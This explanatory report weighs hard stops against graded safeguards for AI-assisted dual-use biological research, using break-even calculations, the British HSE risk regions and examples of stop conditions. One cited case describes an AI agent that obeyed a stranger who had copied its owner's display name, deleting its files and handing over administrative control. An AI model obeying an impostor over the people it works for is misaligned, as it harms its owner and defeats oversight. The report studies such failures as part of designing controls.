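# Hard stops and graded safeguards in dual-use biological work with AI

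## What hard stops and graded safeguards are

Dual-use biological research serves a good purpose, such as developing a new vaccine, but could also be used to cause serious harm. AI systems now help plan this research, design the molecules in it and, in some laboratories, run the experiments. People who oversee such work have two basic ways of handling a risky step. A hard stop is a rule that halts the step as soon as a stated condition is met, without weighing the benefits at that moment. Graded mitigation lets the work continue under safeguards that are stricter when the assessed risk is higher.

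Tools, as well as projects, can be dual use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours, and it listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Anyone sorting software into safe and dangerous kinds would have classified that model as safe.

### Accidents and misuse

Biological work can cause harm by accident or on purpose, and the field has a separate term for guarding against each. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices, controls and containment that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure, contamination or release. Biosecurity covers the protection and control of dangerous materials and information against theft, misuse and intentional release. A technician falling ill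 because of a torn glove is a biosafety failure, while a technician smuggling a sample out of the building is a biosecurity failure.

The two overlap a good deal in practice. A locked freezer with a sign-out sheet, for example, helps with both. According to *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, an August 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, laboratory accidents are frequent but usually minor, while misuse is rarer and often more severe. The report also describes a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new entrants and under-resourced laboratories that mean no harm but work at the edge of the usual rules or outside them. AI may well enlarge that group, because it lets more people attempt advanced work.

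### The design-build-test-learn cycle

Synthetic biologists, who engineer living systems and their parts, describe their work as a loop with four phases. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes each phase. In the design phase, researchers decide what to make and plan it, often on a computer. In the build phase, they make it. In the test phase, they check whether it behaves as expected, and in the learn phase, they use the results to improve the next design. Most projects repeat the loop many times.

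Build is the phase that matters most for safeguards because it turns a digital design into a physical thing. Before that phase, a mistake affects only a file. The National Academies found that AI gives its largest uplift (how much better a person does a task with an AI system than without it) in coming up with ideas and designing, which both happen before Build.

Trials with novices support the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues report a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve performance on laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with such models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The gap between laboratory and computer-based results may be closing. The models in the laboratory trial are well over a year old, and according to a later analysis that Chan and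 colleagues also cite, people have overstated how much the need for hands-on know-how protects us.

### What each kind of system contributes

A workflow is all the steps from research question to publication or release, and several kinds of AI system can be used in it. General language models find and combine published information, write code, and help to plan experiments and work out why one failed. Biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, predict the effects of changes to a sequence or propose new sequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which grew out of a roundtable of more than 50 experts, says that general models add to risk by making biological work easier for many people, while specialised design tools may add to it by extending what a skilled group can do.

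An agent is an AI system that plans several steps and acts through tools such as software, ordering systems or laboratory robots. These tools greatly affect the risk because they let a language model that could otherwise only produce text carry out some of the work itself, such as placing orders.

Automated laboratories run experiments from software instructions, and some, called cloud laboratories, take those instructions from remote customers. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and had it look for cheaper ways to make a harmless test protein. Over six months, the system designed and tested 29,527 different reaction mixtures and cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best earlier result. People mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies.

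In 2025 the National Academies still classed fully self-driving laboratories as a future capability. In November 2026 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published AutoDNA, a laboratory in which agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reported for China Science Daily that one full run, which wrote data into DNA and read it back, took 11,382 hardware operations. The laboratory was not fully autonomous, because people built and configured it, prepared the reagents and stepped in when equipment failed, as Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*.

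DNA synthesis providers are companies that make physical DNA to order. A sequence from any of these models is only text until somebody synthesises it, so the provider is a natural place for a check. Edward You, who helped shape the US guidance as an FBI agent, explains in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that providers screen both the customer and the ordered sequence under a voluntary approach that dates from 2010.

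*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) arranges most of these pieces in a stack, with each layer building on the ones below. The table is a condensed version of the paper's.

| Layer | What it adds | What could go wrong | Safeguards they suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Better surveillance and design of countermeasures | Biased or poisoned data; unexpected capabilities in models | Records of origin, curation, tiered access |
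| Biological AI models | Predictions across microbes and their hosts | Broader reasoning over whole genomes | Capability evaluations, documentation, access logs |
| Agents | Faster work across disciplines | Broad goals become executable plans, with less need for know-how | Audit logs, limits on tools, human approval, adversarial testing |
| Build and test automation | Faster, more repeatable experiments | Loss of a bottleneck that has hindered misuse | Lists of permitted protocols, inventory checks, anomaly detection |
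| Public health response | Earlier detection, quicker countermeasures | Controls so strict that they slow preparedness | Models and partnerships cleared before an emergency |

Their main claim is that no single layer determines the risk. A design model or a cloud laboratory may be fairly ordinary on its own. Connecting the two through an agent with broad permissions changes speed, scale and access at once, for a public health agency as much as for anyone else.

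### Stops, gates, tiers and logs

Several safeguards fall between halting work and leaving it alone. A gate is a point where work waits for a named person or body to approve it. Unlike a hard stop, a gate lets the work continue if it is approved. A tier is a risk class with a fixed set of safeguards, so once someone has placed a project in a tier, nobody has to argue about each safeguard separately. A log only records what happened, for someone to check later. A trigger is the observable fact that sets off a stop, a gate or a change of tier.

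The US policy contains both a stop and a gate. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes and could do serious damage to society. Federal funding for such research is "Prohibited". Funding for research that could only potentially lead to one of the outcomes is "Permissible following review" by an independent body, which checks that the project is not prohibited. If work already under way may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours.

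In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), a chemistry group in Toronto, let an agent choose and submit measurements on a real instrument during a search for a better way to make a dye. A researcher approved the campaign once, including its method, allowed samples and a limit of 20 injections into the instrument. After that, the agent needed no sign-off for individual measurements. Software refused requests outside the limits, a database recorded every action, and an emergency stop overrode everything. During one stretch of nearly eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples while the researcher sent no messages.

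About 20 minutes after approving the same campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the record without passing through the approval step. This hardly matters for a dye, but an approval step that people can bypass afterwards is closer to a record of decisions than a control on them.

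### A vaccine project from question to publication

Suppose a university group wants to improve one component of an influenza vaccine, a viral surface protein that loses its useful shape too easily. The group has an AI agent, a protein design model and an account with a cloud laboratory. The task is realistic, since Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used a protein model to design stabilised versions of a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu and then validated them in the laboratory.

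The agent begins by reading papers and summarising what others have tried. A log is probably a sufficient safeguard at this stage. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) argues more generally that broad automation is acceptable for exploratory analysis, but experimental design needs approval gates, audit logs and expert oversight.

Next the design model proposes variants of the protein. This is still computation, which the US policy does not prohibit unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The group might also log this step and have a scientist review the shortlist. But it could sensibly write a hard stop against changing the objective from a protein that keeps its shape in a vial to a live virus that spreads better, since no version of its vaccine project needs that change.

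When the agent prepares an order for DNA, the work is about to become physical, so this is a good place for a gate. A named person reads the order and approves it before it is sent. The synthesis company's screening is another gate, and it is valuable because the people who do it have no stake in the project.

When the cloud laboratory receives the experiment, it checks that its machines can carry it out, but this is not a safety review. AutoDNA, for example, tests its instrument code in simulation first, which could catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in place. Turner stresses that screening for misuse needs a separate assessment of the proposed work, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that only some cloud laboratories screen for dangerous requests. The group therefore needs its own safeguards at this step. It could copy the Toronto arrangement, with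 one approval for a defined set of materials and procedures, a log of every action, and a hard stop if the agent asks for anything outside the set.

After the agent analyses the results, the loop starts again. Logging is enough while the next round resembles the last. A round that introduces a new material or a new kind of test should go back to the gate, and this is easy to forget after many rounds.

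Finally, the group wants to publish. The US policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts near the prohibited category. Editors would apply this check, and a paper about a more stable vaccine protein would normally pass it. The group may also have retrained the design model on its own data and want to publish the weights, the parameters that let anyone run and alter a copy. Nobody can withdraw the weights once others have downloaded them. Irreversible release is one of the three conditions that people most often propose as grounds for a hard stop, along with autonomous execution of laboratory procedures and work on extreme-risk pathogens.

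If all goes well, the group passes four gates, fills a great many log files and never meets a stop.

### The dispute

People who favour hard stops start from irreversible harms. Once a pathogen has spread through a population, it cannot be recalled, and compensation or better procedures afterwards are a poor remedy. The United States Government holds that in some clear cases the benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, and that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance."

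They also distrust case-by-case weighing, because the person doing it may have a grant about to expire and a rival group close behind, and can always point to some benefit. GovAI worries that competitive pressure may lead people to cut corners, and it recommends that standards for self-driving laboratories include conditions under which experiments halt for review. The Toronto episode slightly supports this view, since the limit moved within 20 minutes even though nothing in the account suggests that the researcher was under unusual pressure.

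Supporters of grading answer that the same act can be harmless in one setting and alarming in another. Luhachack and colleagues contrast an automated laboratory that fine-tunes the production of an enzyme with one that does open-ended work on pathogens. They write that their if-then approach, which links observed developments to evaluations and responses, is not meant as "a binary alarm system", and they warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the tools that an outbreak response needs. The vaccine group's project illustrates this concern, because a seemingly prudent rule against using AI to design proteins from dangerous viruses would have ended it at its second step.

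The US ban has drawn the same objection. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts fear limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

Much of this disagreement is about whether anyone can draw a line narrow enough to cover the dangerous work and little else. Chan and colleagues say that developers and policymakers have not yet settled which model capabilities create the greatest risk. That weakens the case for confident bright lines, but also for grading, because whoever assigns a project to a tier needs the same missing knowledge.

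Few systems use only one kind of rule. In Toronto, a single instrument had a gate, a log and an emergency stop. Even the US prohibition has a footnote to its definition that calls for reviewers to weigh the possible benefit for medical countermeasures against the possible harm to society. A stop of this kind still depends on someone's judgement about how to classify the work before the rule applies. Most of the practical argument is therefore about where to use hard stops and where to use graded safeguards.

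## Deciding whether a step needs a stop or a safeguard

A simple calculation gives how well safeguards must perform for a step to be worth taking. If someone can show that the safeguards perform that well, the step belongs under graded mitigation. If nobody can, it is a candidate for a hard stop.

### The break-even test

The calculation needs four quantities. B is the net benefit of going ahead, after paying for the safeguards. The chance that the step leads to severe harm without any safeguards is p, and L is the loss if that happens. Finally, e is the share of this harm that the safeguards prevent, so it is 0 if they do nothing and 1 if they are perfect. With safeguards in place the expected loss is p(1 − e)L, and going ahead pays only if

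B > p(1 − e)L

Rearranging gives the value of e at which the step breaks even:

e* = 1 − B/(pL)

Suppose a step has a net benefit of $10 million and, without safeguards, a one in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real project. The table shows how well safeguards must perform for losses of different sizes.

| Loss (L) | Expected loss without safeguards (pL) | Share of harm the safeguards must prevent (e*) | Tests in a row without a miss needed to show it |
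|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | 0 | none |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 0.90 | 29 |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 0.99 | 299 |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | 0.999 | 2,995 |

For a loss of $10 billion, the benefit covers the expected harm. Above that, each tenfold increase in the loss cuts the share of harm that may get through by a factor of ten. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sets out how Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes decisions, valued preventing one death at about £1 million. At that rate, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of £100 billion and a million deaths to £1 trillion, not counting economic damage.

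The last column treats e as the fraction of dangerous attempts that the safeguards catch. Safeguards that caught only 90% of attempts would have less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so catching all 29 in testing is fairly good evidence that they do better. These numbers are minimums because they are enough only if the tests resemble real attempts, and a person who wants to cause harm will look for a method that nobody tested.

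B and e also depend on each other, because safeguards cost money. In the $100 billion case, the step just breaks even when safeguards prevent exactly 90% of the harm. Adding a $5 million safeguard that raises e to 0.94 cuts B to $5 million, which raises the required e to 0.95. The step is then safer but no longer breaks even.

### What each proposed stop condition changes

A release that cannot be recalled permanently removes control over e. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, and Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, point out that once developers publish a model's weights, they can neither add safeguards nor monitor misuse. Safeguards that stay under their owner's control can still be fixed. For example, when researchers found a weakness in the software that screens DNA orders, it could be patched.

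For a release, the formula should therefore use the lowest e that the safeguards will have over the life of the copies. Suppose a model's built-in limits prevent 95% of the harm on the day of release, and users later remove them. In the $100 billion case, the expected loss rises from $5 million to $100 million, and the developer cannot bring it back down.

Autonomous execution removes the person who might notice a problem, and often the time in which to notice it. If an automated check catches 80% of dangerous requests and a human reviewer catches 90% of the rest, together they catch 98%, well above the 90% that the $100 billion case requires. Without the reviewer, e falls to 0.80 and the expected loss rises from $2 million to $20 million. Autonomy probably also makes the work cheaper, but the net benefit would have to double, from $10 million to $20 million, to break even. The example is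 somewhat generous to the reviewer, since it assumes that the two checks miss different things and that the reviewer is as careful when tired, late in a long run, as when fresh.

Extreme-risk pathogens raise L and, as the table shows, the required performance soon takes thousands of tests to demonstrate. For these pathogens, the most realistic tests are also dangerous. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) argues that nobody should create agents that an AI tool predicts to be highly pathogenic just to test its predictions. The safeguards might be good enough, but there would be no acceptable way to show it.

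These differences affect how strong the case for a stop is. A laboratory can restore most of the oversight that autonomy removes by putting a person back at the right point, so a gate may work as well as a stop. It can't do this for model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### The value of waiting

The break-even test assumes that a group must decide now or never, but often the group could wait a year and know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that when a step is irreversible and better information is coming, planners who simply compare the average outcomes as they look today will take the step too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. The result holds even for people who do not mind risk, because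 the gain from waiting comes from being able to act on what they learn.

A two-period example with invented numbers shows how this works. A group can publish the weights of a biological AI model this year, next year or never. Publication is worth $10 million in each year that the model is public. The model has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and if it is, publishing it in either year causes an expected loss of $150 million. An evaluation will show by next year whether the model is dangerous.

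- If the group publishes now, it gains $20 million and faces an expected loss of $15 million, which leaves $5 million.
- If it never publishes, it gets nothing.
- If it waits, it gives up this year's $10 million. Next year there is a nine in ten chance that the model proves harmless and the group publishes it for $10 million. Otherwise it keeps the weights private. The expected value is $9 million.

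An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare $5 million with nothing and recommend publication, but waiting is worth $4 million more than publishing now. This extra amount is called quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice.

The result depends heavily on how good the evaluation is. If it gave the group no useful information, waiting would have no value, since publishing next year would bring $10 million against an expected loss of $15 million. If it never raised false alarms but missed some dangerous models, waiting would be better than publishing now only if it caught more than about 71% of them. A pause therefore makes sense when somebody can say what the group will learn and roughly when. A stop justified this way needs a restart condition that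 specifies what the group must learn.

The theory also assumes that people can learn without taking the irreversible step. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, call this "a very important assumption" and illustrate it with a wild relative of maize that researchers found in a remote part of Mexico. Farmers might benefit from the plant, but only if researchers could find and study it while its habitat survived. In the paper's partly hypothetical numbers, the expected future benefits of developing the land were about four times those of preserving it. The chance to learn was still worth $328 million, and development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

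In biology, the assumption that waiting will provide information sometimes fails. A laboratory may be able to learn how an agent behaves over a long run only by letting it do one. In that case, a small, reversible trial makes more sense than waiting. Managed access, where vetted users work with a model that the developer still controls, can serve as a similar trial before the weights are released. If managed access earned the group in the example $6 million this year and added no risk, waiting to publish would be worth $15 million, three times as much as publishing now.

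Delay can also do irreversible damage. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where waiting avoids unrecoverable costs but lets warming continue. In the example above, publishing now becomes the better choice if the model would bring more than $14 million in the first year, and during an outbreak it might bring far more. The OECD also reports that in a study of Costa Rican forests, quasi-option value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary benefits correctly. Quasi-option value should probably settle close decisions, not replace the rest of the analysis.

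The irreversibility effect holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to publish weights. Economists have disagreed about whether it also holds for choices of degree, such as how far to scale up an experiment. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that it holds widely for these choices too, and that the real exceptions are rather special.

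### Three regions of risk

The break-even test does not account for who gains and who loses. The $10 million may go to a laboratory and its funders, while the loss falls on people who have never heard of the project. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, because a large enough benefit can justify any expected loss. HSE raises this second objection to purely economic criteria, saying that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised".

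HSE divides risks into three regions, a scheme it first developed for nuclear power stations and later extended to hazards in general. The numbers in the table are guidelines for one person's risk of death from an activity.

| Region | How the regulator treats the activity | Risk of death per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Rules it out whatever its benefits, unless changes reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public |
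| Tolerable | Allows it if the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Usually asks for nothing more | Below 1 in a million |

The top region is a hard stop with an exception, and the middle region holds the graded safeguards. The US policy has much the same structure, with prohibited and reviewable classes of research. The British scheme is still in use, and HSE said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

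In the middle region, an operator can refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, repeats figures that a former head of HSE suggested at a public inquiry. For risks to the public, the cost should reach about twice the safeguard's benefit before the operator can refuse it when the risk is low, and about ten times when the risk is higher.

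This test is demanding in the $100 billion case. Raising e from 0.90 to 0.95 prevents $5 million of expected harm, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to that much on it. A factor of ten would require spending up to $50 million, which is five times the net benefit of the whole step. Most groups would give up the work at that price, so a graded system can end a project without prohibiting anything.

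ONR notes that a risk can remain unacceptable even after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it, and that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk. If ONR judges the risk at an ageing plant to be intolerable, it expects the operator to shut the plant down unless there is no safer alternative. This exception also matters for laboratories, because stopping an experiment halfway may be more dangerous than bringing it to a safe state first.

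Biology can borrow the structure of the British approach, especially the idea of deciding where benefits stop counting before anyone with a promising project asks for an exception. Copying the numbers would be a mistake. For a large industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is greater than one in 5,000 per year. HSE derived this limit from a group of industrial installations on the Thames and warns that it may not suit very different kinds of hazard. Lowering the limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives one in 100 million per year for an accident that kills a million people, and no laboratory could show that it meets that limit.

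### Rules and standards

Fixing a line in advance has drawbacks, which Kaplow (1992) analyses for law in general in *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as a speed limit, is set before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides much of what it requires afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the answer for many situations at once. Standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People can also find out more easily what a rule requires, so they are more likely to follow it.

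A rule is therefore worth writing when similar decisions recur often. Automated laboratories suit rules well, since no committee could judge thousands of hardware operations one by one. Proposals to work on an extreme-risk pathogen are much rarer and differ more from each other, so judging each one takes less effort than writing rules in advance. But a judgement made after the work is no use once a pathogen has spread. A review board that meets before the work starts solves this timing problem, although it leaves the reviewers with considerable discretion.

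Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law is. Hard stops and graded mitigation can each take either form, although people often equate hard stops with rules and graded mitigation with standards. A scheme of four tiers, each with a fixed list of safeguards, is a detailed rule. A stop that applies to "unacceptably dangerous" experiments is a standard, since nobody knows what it covers until somebody decides. The US ban mixes the two, with a fixed list of outcomes that reviewers have to interpret.

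Any line fixed in advance will stop some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. Suppose 100 proposals match the wording of a stop. One is dangerous, with an expected loss of $500 million, and the other 99 are worth $1 million each. Stopping all of them costs $99 million in lost benefits. If reviewers judge each proposal and miss a dangerous one 20% of the time, the expected loss is about the same, at $100 million. Case-by-case judgement is therefore better when reviewers are more accurate than this, provided that reviews are cheap and seldom block harmless work. The stop is better if reviewers are less accurate, or if its wording is narrower and catches fewer harmless proposals.

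Applicants may also try to influence reviewers. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) finds that standards let a regulator learn from what people do and adjust its requirements. But participants who are large relative to the market will act to shape the eventual standard, which they cannot do with a rule. This seems relevant to AI in biology, where a few developers could strongly influence what counts as a reasonable safeguard.

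### When nobody knows the odds

The main objection to the break-even test is that nobody knows p or L. *Towards Risk Analysis* describes misuse as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, and finds that the data for calculating the probabilities are not available, so assessors have to rely on expert judgement. Suppose the experts' guesses for p run from one in 100,000 to one in 100. If the benefit is $10 million and the possible loss is $100 billion, the step needs no safeguards to break even at the low guess, but at the high guess its safeguards must prevent 99% of the harm.

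A large enough L also seems to rule out everything. Someone might claim that an ordinary scientific paper has a one in a million chance of leading to $100 trillion of damage. The expected loss would be $100 million, as in the main example, so the paper would also need safeguards that prevent 90% of it. HSE acknowledges this danger, reporting the criticism that strict limits can lead to decisions based on worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", which overestimate risks and waste money.

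One reply is to require a credible causal path before counting the loss. ONR expects operators to assess only reasonably foreseeable risks that they can control or influence. For deliberate misuse, *Towards Risk Analysis* uses a six-link chain from forming an intention to releasing a pathogen, and anyone who wants a stop could be asked which link the step would strengthen. The answer affects how much the risk rises. If every link has to succeed, raising the chance of success at an easy link from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the overall probability by an eighth, while raising it at a hard link from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the overall probability by five.

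Hanke and colleagues apply a similar filter to biological AI models. They would require review before a model's development begins if people can reasonably anticipate that it will have a capability of concern, or if its training data include sensitive pathogen data. They argue this is feasible because developers build many of these models for one known purpose, such as predicting which mutations help a virus escape immunity. Reviewers would recommend against developing a model only as a last resort, when it would greatly help misuse, offer few benefits and have no adequate safeguards.

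Hanke and colleagues admit that even experts apply the phrase "reasonably anticipated" differently, and they suggest using at least two independent reviewers and a set of worked examples. The filter will also tend to miss new dangers, because it requires a causal path, which is easier to describe for dangers that people have already thought of.

Another reply is that stopping research can cause harm as well. If a small chance of an enormous loss counts against a project, a small chance of preventing one should count in its favour. Let q be the chance that the research prevents a disaster of the same size, and leave that benefit out of B. The condition for going ahead becomes

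B + qL > p(1 − e)L

When L is very large, B hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether q is larger than p(1 − e), so a large L alone doesn't settle it. If p is one in 1,000 and safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, the research needs a better than one in 10,000 chance of preventing a comparable disaster.

Researchers can exaggerate q as easily as their critics can exaggerate p. Hanke and colleagues would ask developers for a clear near-term use in public health, with a timeframe and the conditions for success. They would also ask whether a less risky approach could bring similar benefits, which is perhaps the more useful question. If a safer method would prevent the same disaster, q should include only the extra chance of preventing it that the riskier method adds.

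Stops can also shift risk elsewhere. HSE gives the example of a banned solvent that people replace with a more hazardous one. Hanke and colleagues worry that slow or inconsistent reviews could push model development to places with weak oversight. Past halts to research also had downsides, and an estimate of B has to include them.

The estimate of p should also cover only the risk that the step adds. *Towards Risk Analysis* isolates this by comparing each scenario with and without AI. Suppose the chance of severe harm is 0.0008 if a developer keeps a model private, because similar tools are already public, and 0.0010 if it publishes. In the $100 billion case, the added 0.0002 raises the expected loss by $20 million, and the safeguards need to prevent only half of that increase. Using the full 0.0010 would have required them to prevent 90% of the expected loss. Hanke and colleagues likewise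 recommend close review when a model could plausibly exceed what existing open models can do.

This comparison has a weakness when many developers use it. Five releases that each add 0.0002 together add 0.001, yet each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, and each release raises the baseline for the next. A funder or regulator should therefore look at the whole series. The baseline also changes quickly. In 2024, *Towards Risk Analysis* assumed that AI tools could not yet reliably replace any link in the chain. That assumption looks doubtful now that agents are running experiments in automated laboratories.

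Even with all these corrections, p will often remain a rough guess. It can help to turn the formula round and ask how large p would have to be for the step to fail:

p* = B/((1 − e)L)

Suppose a step has a benefit of $10 million and safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm. If the possible loss is $100 billion, the expected remaining harm equals the benefit when the probability of that loss without safeguards is one in 1,000. For a loss of $1 trillion, the break-even probability is one in 10,000. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is well above or well below the break-even figure.

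The range of credible guesses can then settle some cases. A step that passes even with the highest credible p needs little more than a log. One that fails even with the lowest is a good candidate for a stop. If the possible loss is $10 trillion, even a p of one in 100,000 requires safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, and the group should not go ahead without evidence that its safeguards do so. The cases in between need a gate and graded safeguards, or a pause if better information is coming. HSE would lean towards caution here, since its framework requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially when the consequences could be irreversible. But it also warns against "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to delay a decision.

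## Writing a stop condition that can be applied

A group that decides on a hard stop has to write it down. A good stop condition settles the questions that people would otherwise argue about during the work.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) gives an example from 2023. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi told him to wait because officials had agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms and found no unexpected rise in cases. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand kept them from overreacting and would also have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

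### The parts of a stop condition

A complete stop condition has nine parts: the activity it covers, the trigger, the standard of evidence, who may halt the work, what halting means, the time allowed, who must be told, any exceptions, and the restart condition. Many of the clearest examples of failed stop conditions come from other industries, where people have been stopping machines for much longer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) collects many of these examples.

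If a stop covers too broad an activity, it may not survive a challenge. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order to the same effect.

A trigger also needs a standard of evidence, which says how sure people must be that it has occurred. As a condition of its grants, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) required EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan, to tell it at once if viruses in the experiments grew beyond set benchmarks. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that NIH had given only limited guidance on how to comply. NIH learned from a late progress report that growth had met the benchmarks, and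 it did not follow up on that report until nearly two years after the due date. The inspector general concluded that EcoHealth had failed to notify NIH immediately (The Intercept, 2023). According to Fox News, EcoHealth disputed both that it was late and that the experiment had shown "enhanced virus growth" at all.

Even a numerical trigger can fail if nobody has agreed who measures it, how, and when the result is due. A vaguely worded trigger is worse. Congress's auditors found, according to PharmaNewsIntel, that unclear definitions of what researchers could "reasonably anticipate" led to inconsistent reporting. The US policy of July 2026 is somewhat clearer, because its test is whether experts would expect an outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood".

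People can also misread good evidence or have none. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed several alarms on a familiar fault, and a toxic release killed four workers. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway used small explosive charges on the rails to warn drivers to stop, and if no further signal followed, drivers had to treat its absence as a danger signal. A laboratory could likewise treat a missing log or a dead sensor as a trigger for stopping.

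The condition should name someone who must halt the work, and it should also let others halt it. In February 2026 a man's clothing got caught in an escalator near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. California's rule for oil refineries lets any employee recommend a shutdown and gives the operator in charge the authority to order one.

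Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI. In 506 of the 632 incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal or institutional authority. But where the harm was physical, the technical means to stop was usually missing, so a laboratory can't rely on naming a responsible person.

A laboratory that uses AI agents must also decide whether an agent may halt the work. *PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes an agent that checks measurement quality on a materials-analysis instrument. The operator decides for each run whether the agent may stop it. An agent may also obey the wrong person. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrative control to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. It seems reasonable to let many people pause the work but to let only a few, whose identity the software has checked,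 restart it or delete records.

*PACE-SIMS* distinguishes a graceful stop, which completes the current step, from an immediate stop, which loses at most the measurement in progress. The choice matters more with biological material, and the stop condition should describe a safe state, in which staff can leave the halted work without adding danger. In 2013, for example, firefighters dealing with a burning locomotive on a parked oil train in Quebec shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed, but the engine had been supplying the air brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

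Stopping an AI model does not cancel instructions it has already sent. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and none of them undoes an order the agent has already placed. The stop condition therefore also has to cover pending DNA orders and queued experiments. The emergency stop in Toronto blocks new submissions and keeps the agent from waking until a person releases the stop, but Liu and colleagues did not use it during their campaign.

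Time limits work best when halting, reaching the safe state and reporting each have their own. The report should go to someone who has to act on it. California and New York require AI developers to report critical safety incidents to state offices, but Perez points out that neither law specifies what those offices should do next.

Without a restart condition, work may resume because people have lost patience, or never resume. After two battery incidents in 2013, US regulators grounded the Boeing 787 until airlines had modified the battery system by an approved method. They set no fixed end date. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping, and none fully explained when operation could resume.

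### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger can refer to a list of named pathogens and toxins, an outcome the work could produce, a capability of the model, or an action the system is about to take.

| Trigger | How easily people can observe it | What it misses | What it wrongly catches | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Easily, by checking a name or sequence | New or altered organisms that nobody has listed | Harmless work on a listed organism | With each new discovery, unless someone updates it |
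| Outcome | Poorly in advance, better once someone measures it | Results that nobody expected | Defensive research on the same property | Slowly |
| Capability | Only through testing | Dangers that arise when people combine the model with other tools | Every harmless use of a capable model | Within months, as models improve |
| Action | Easily, if it passes through monitored software | Actions taken elsewhere, and the purpose behind permitted ones | Unusual but harmless requests | Slowly, until the system gets new tools |

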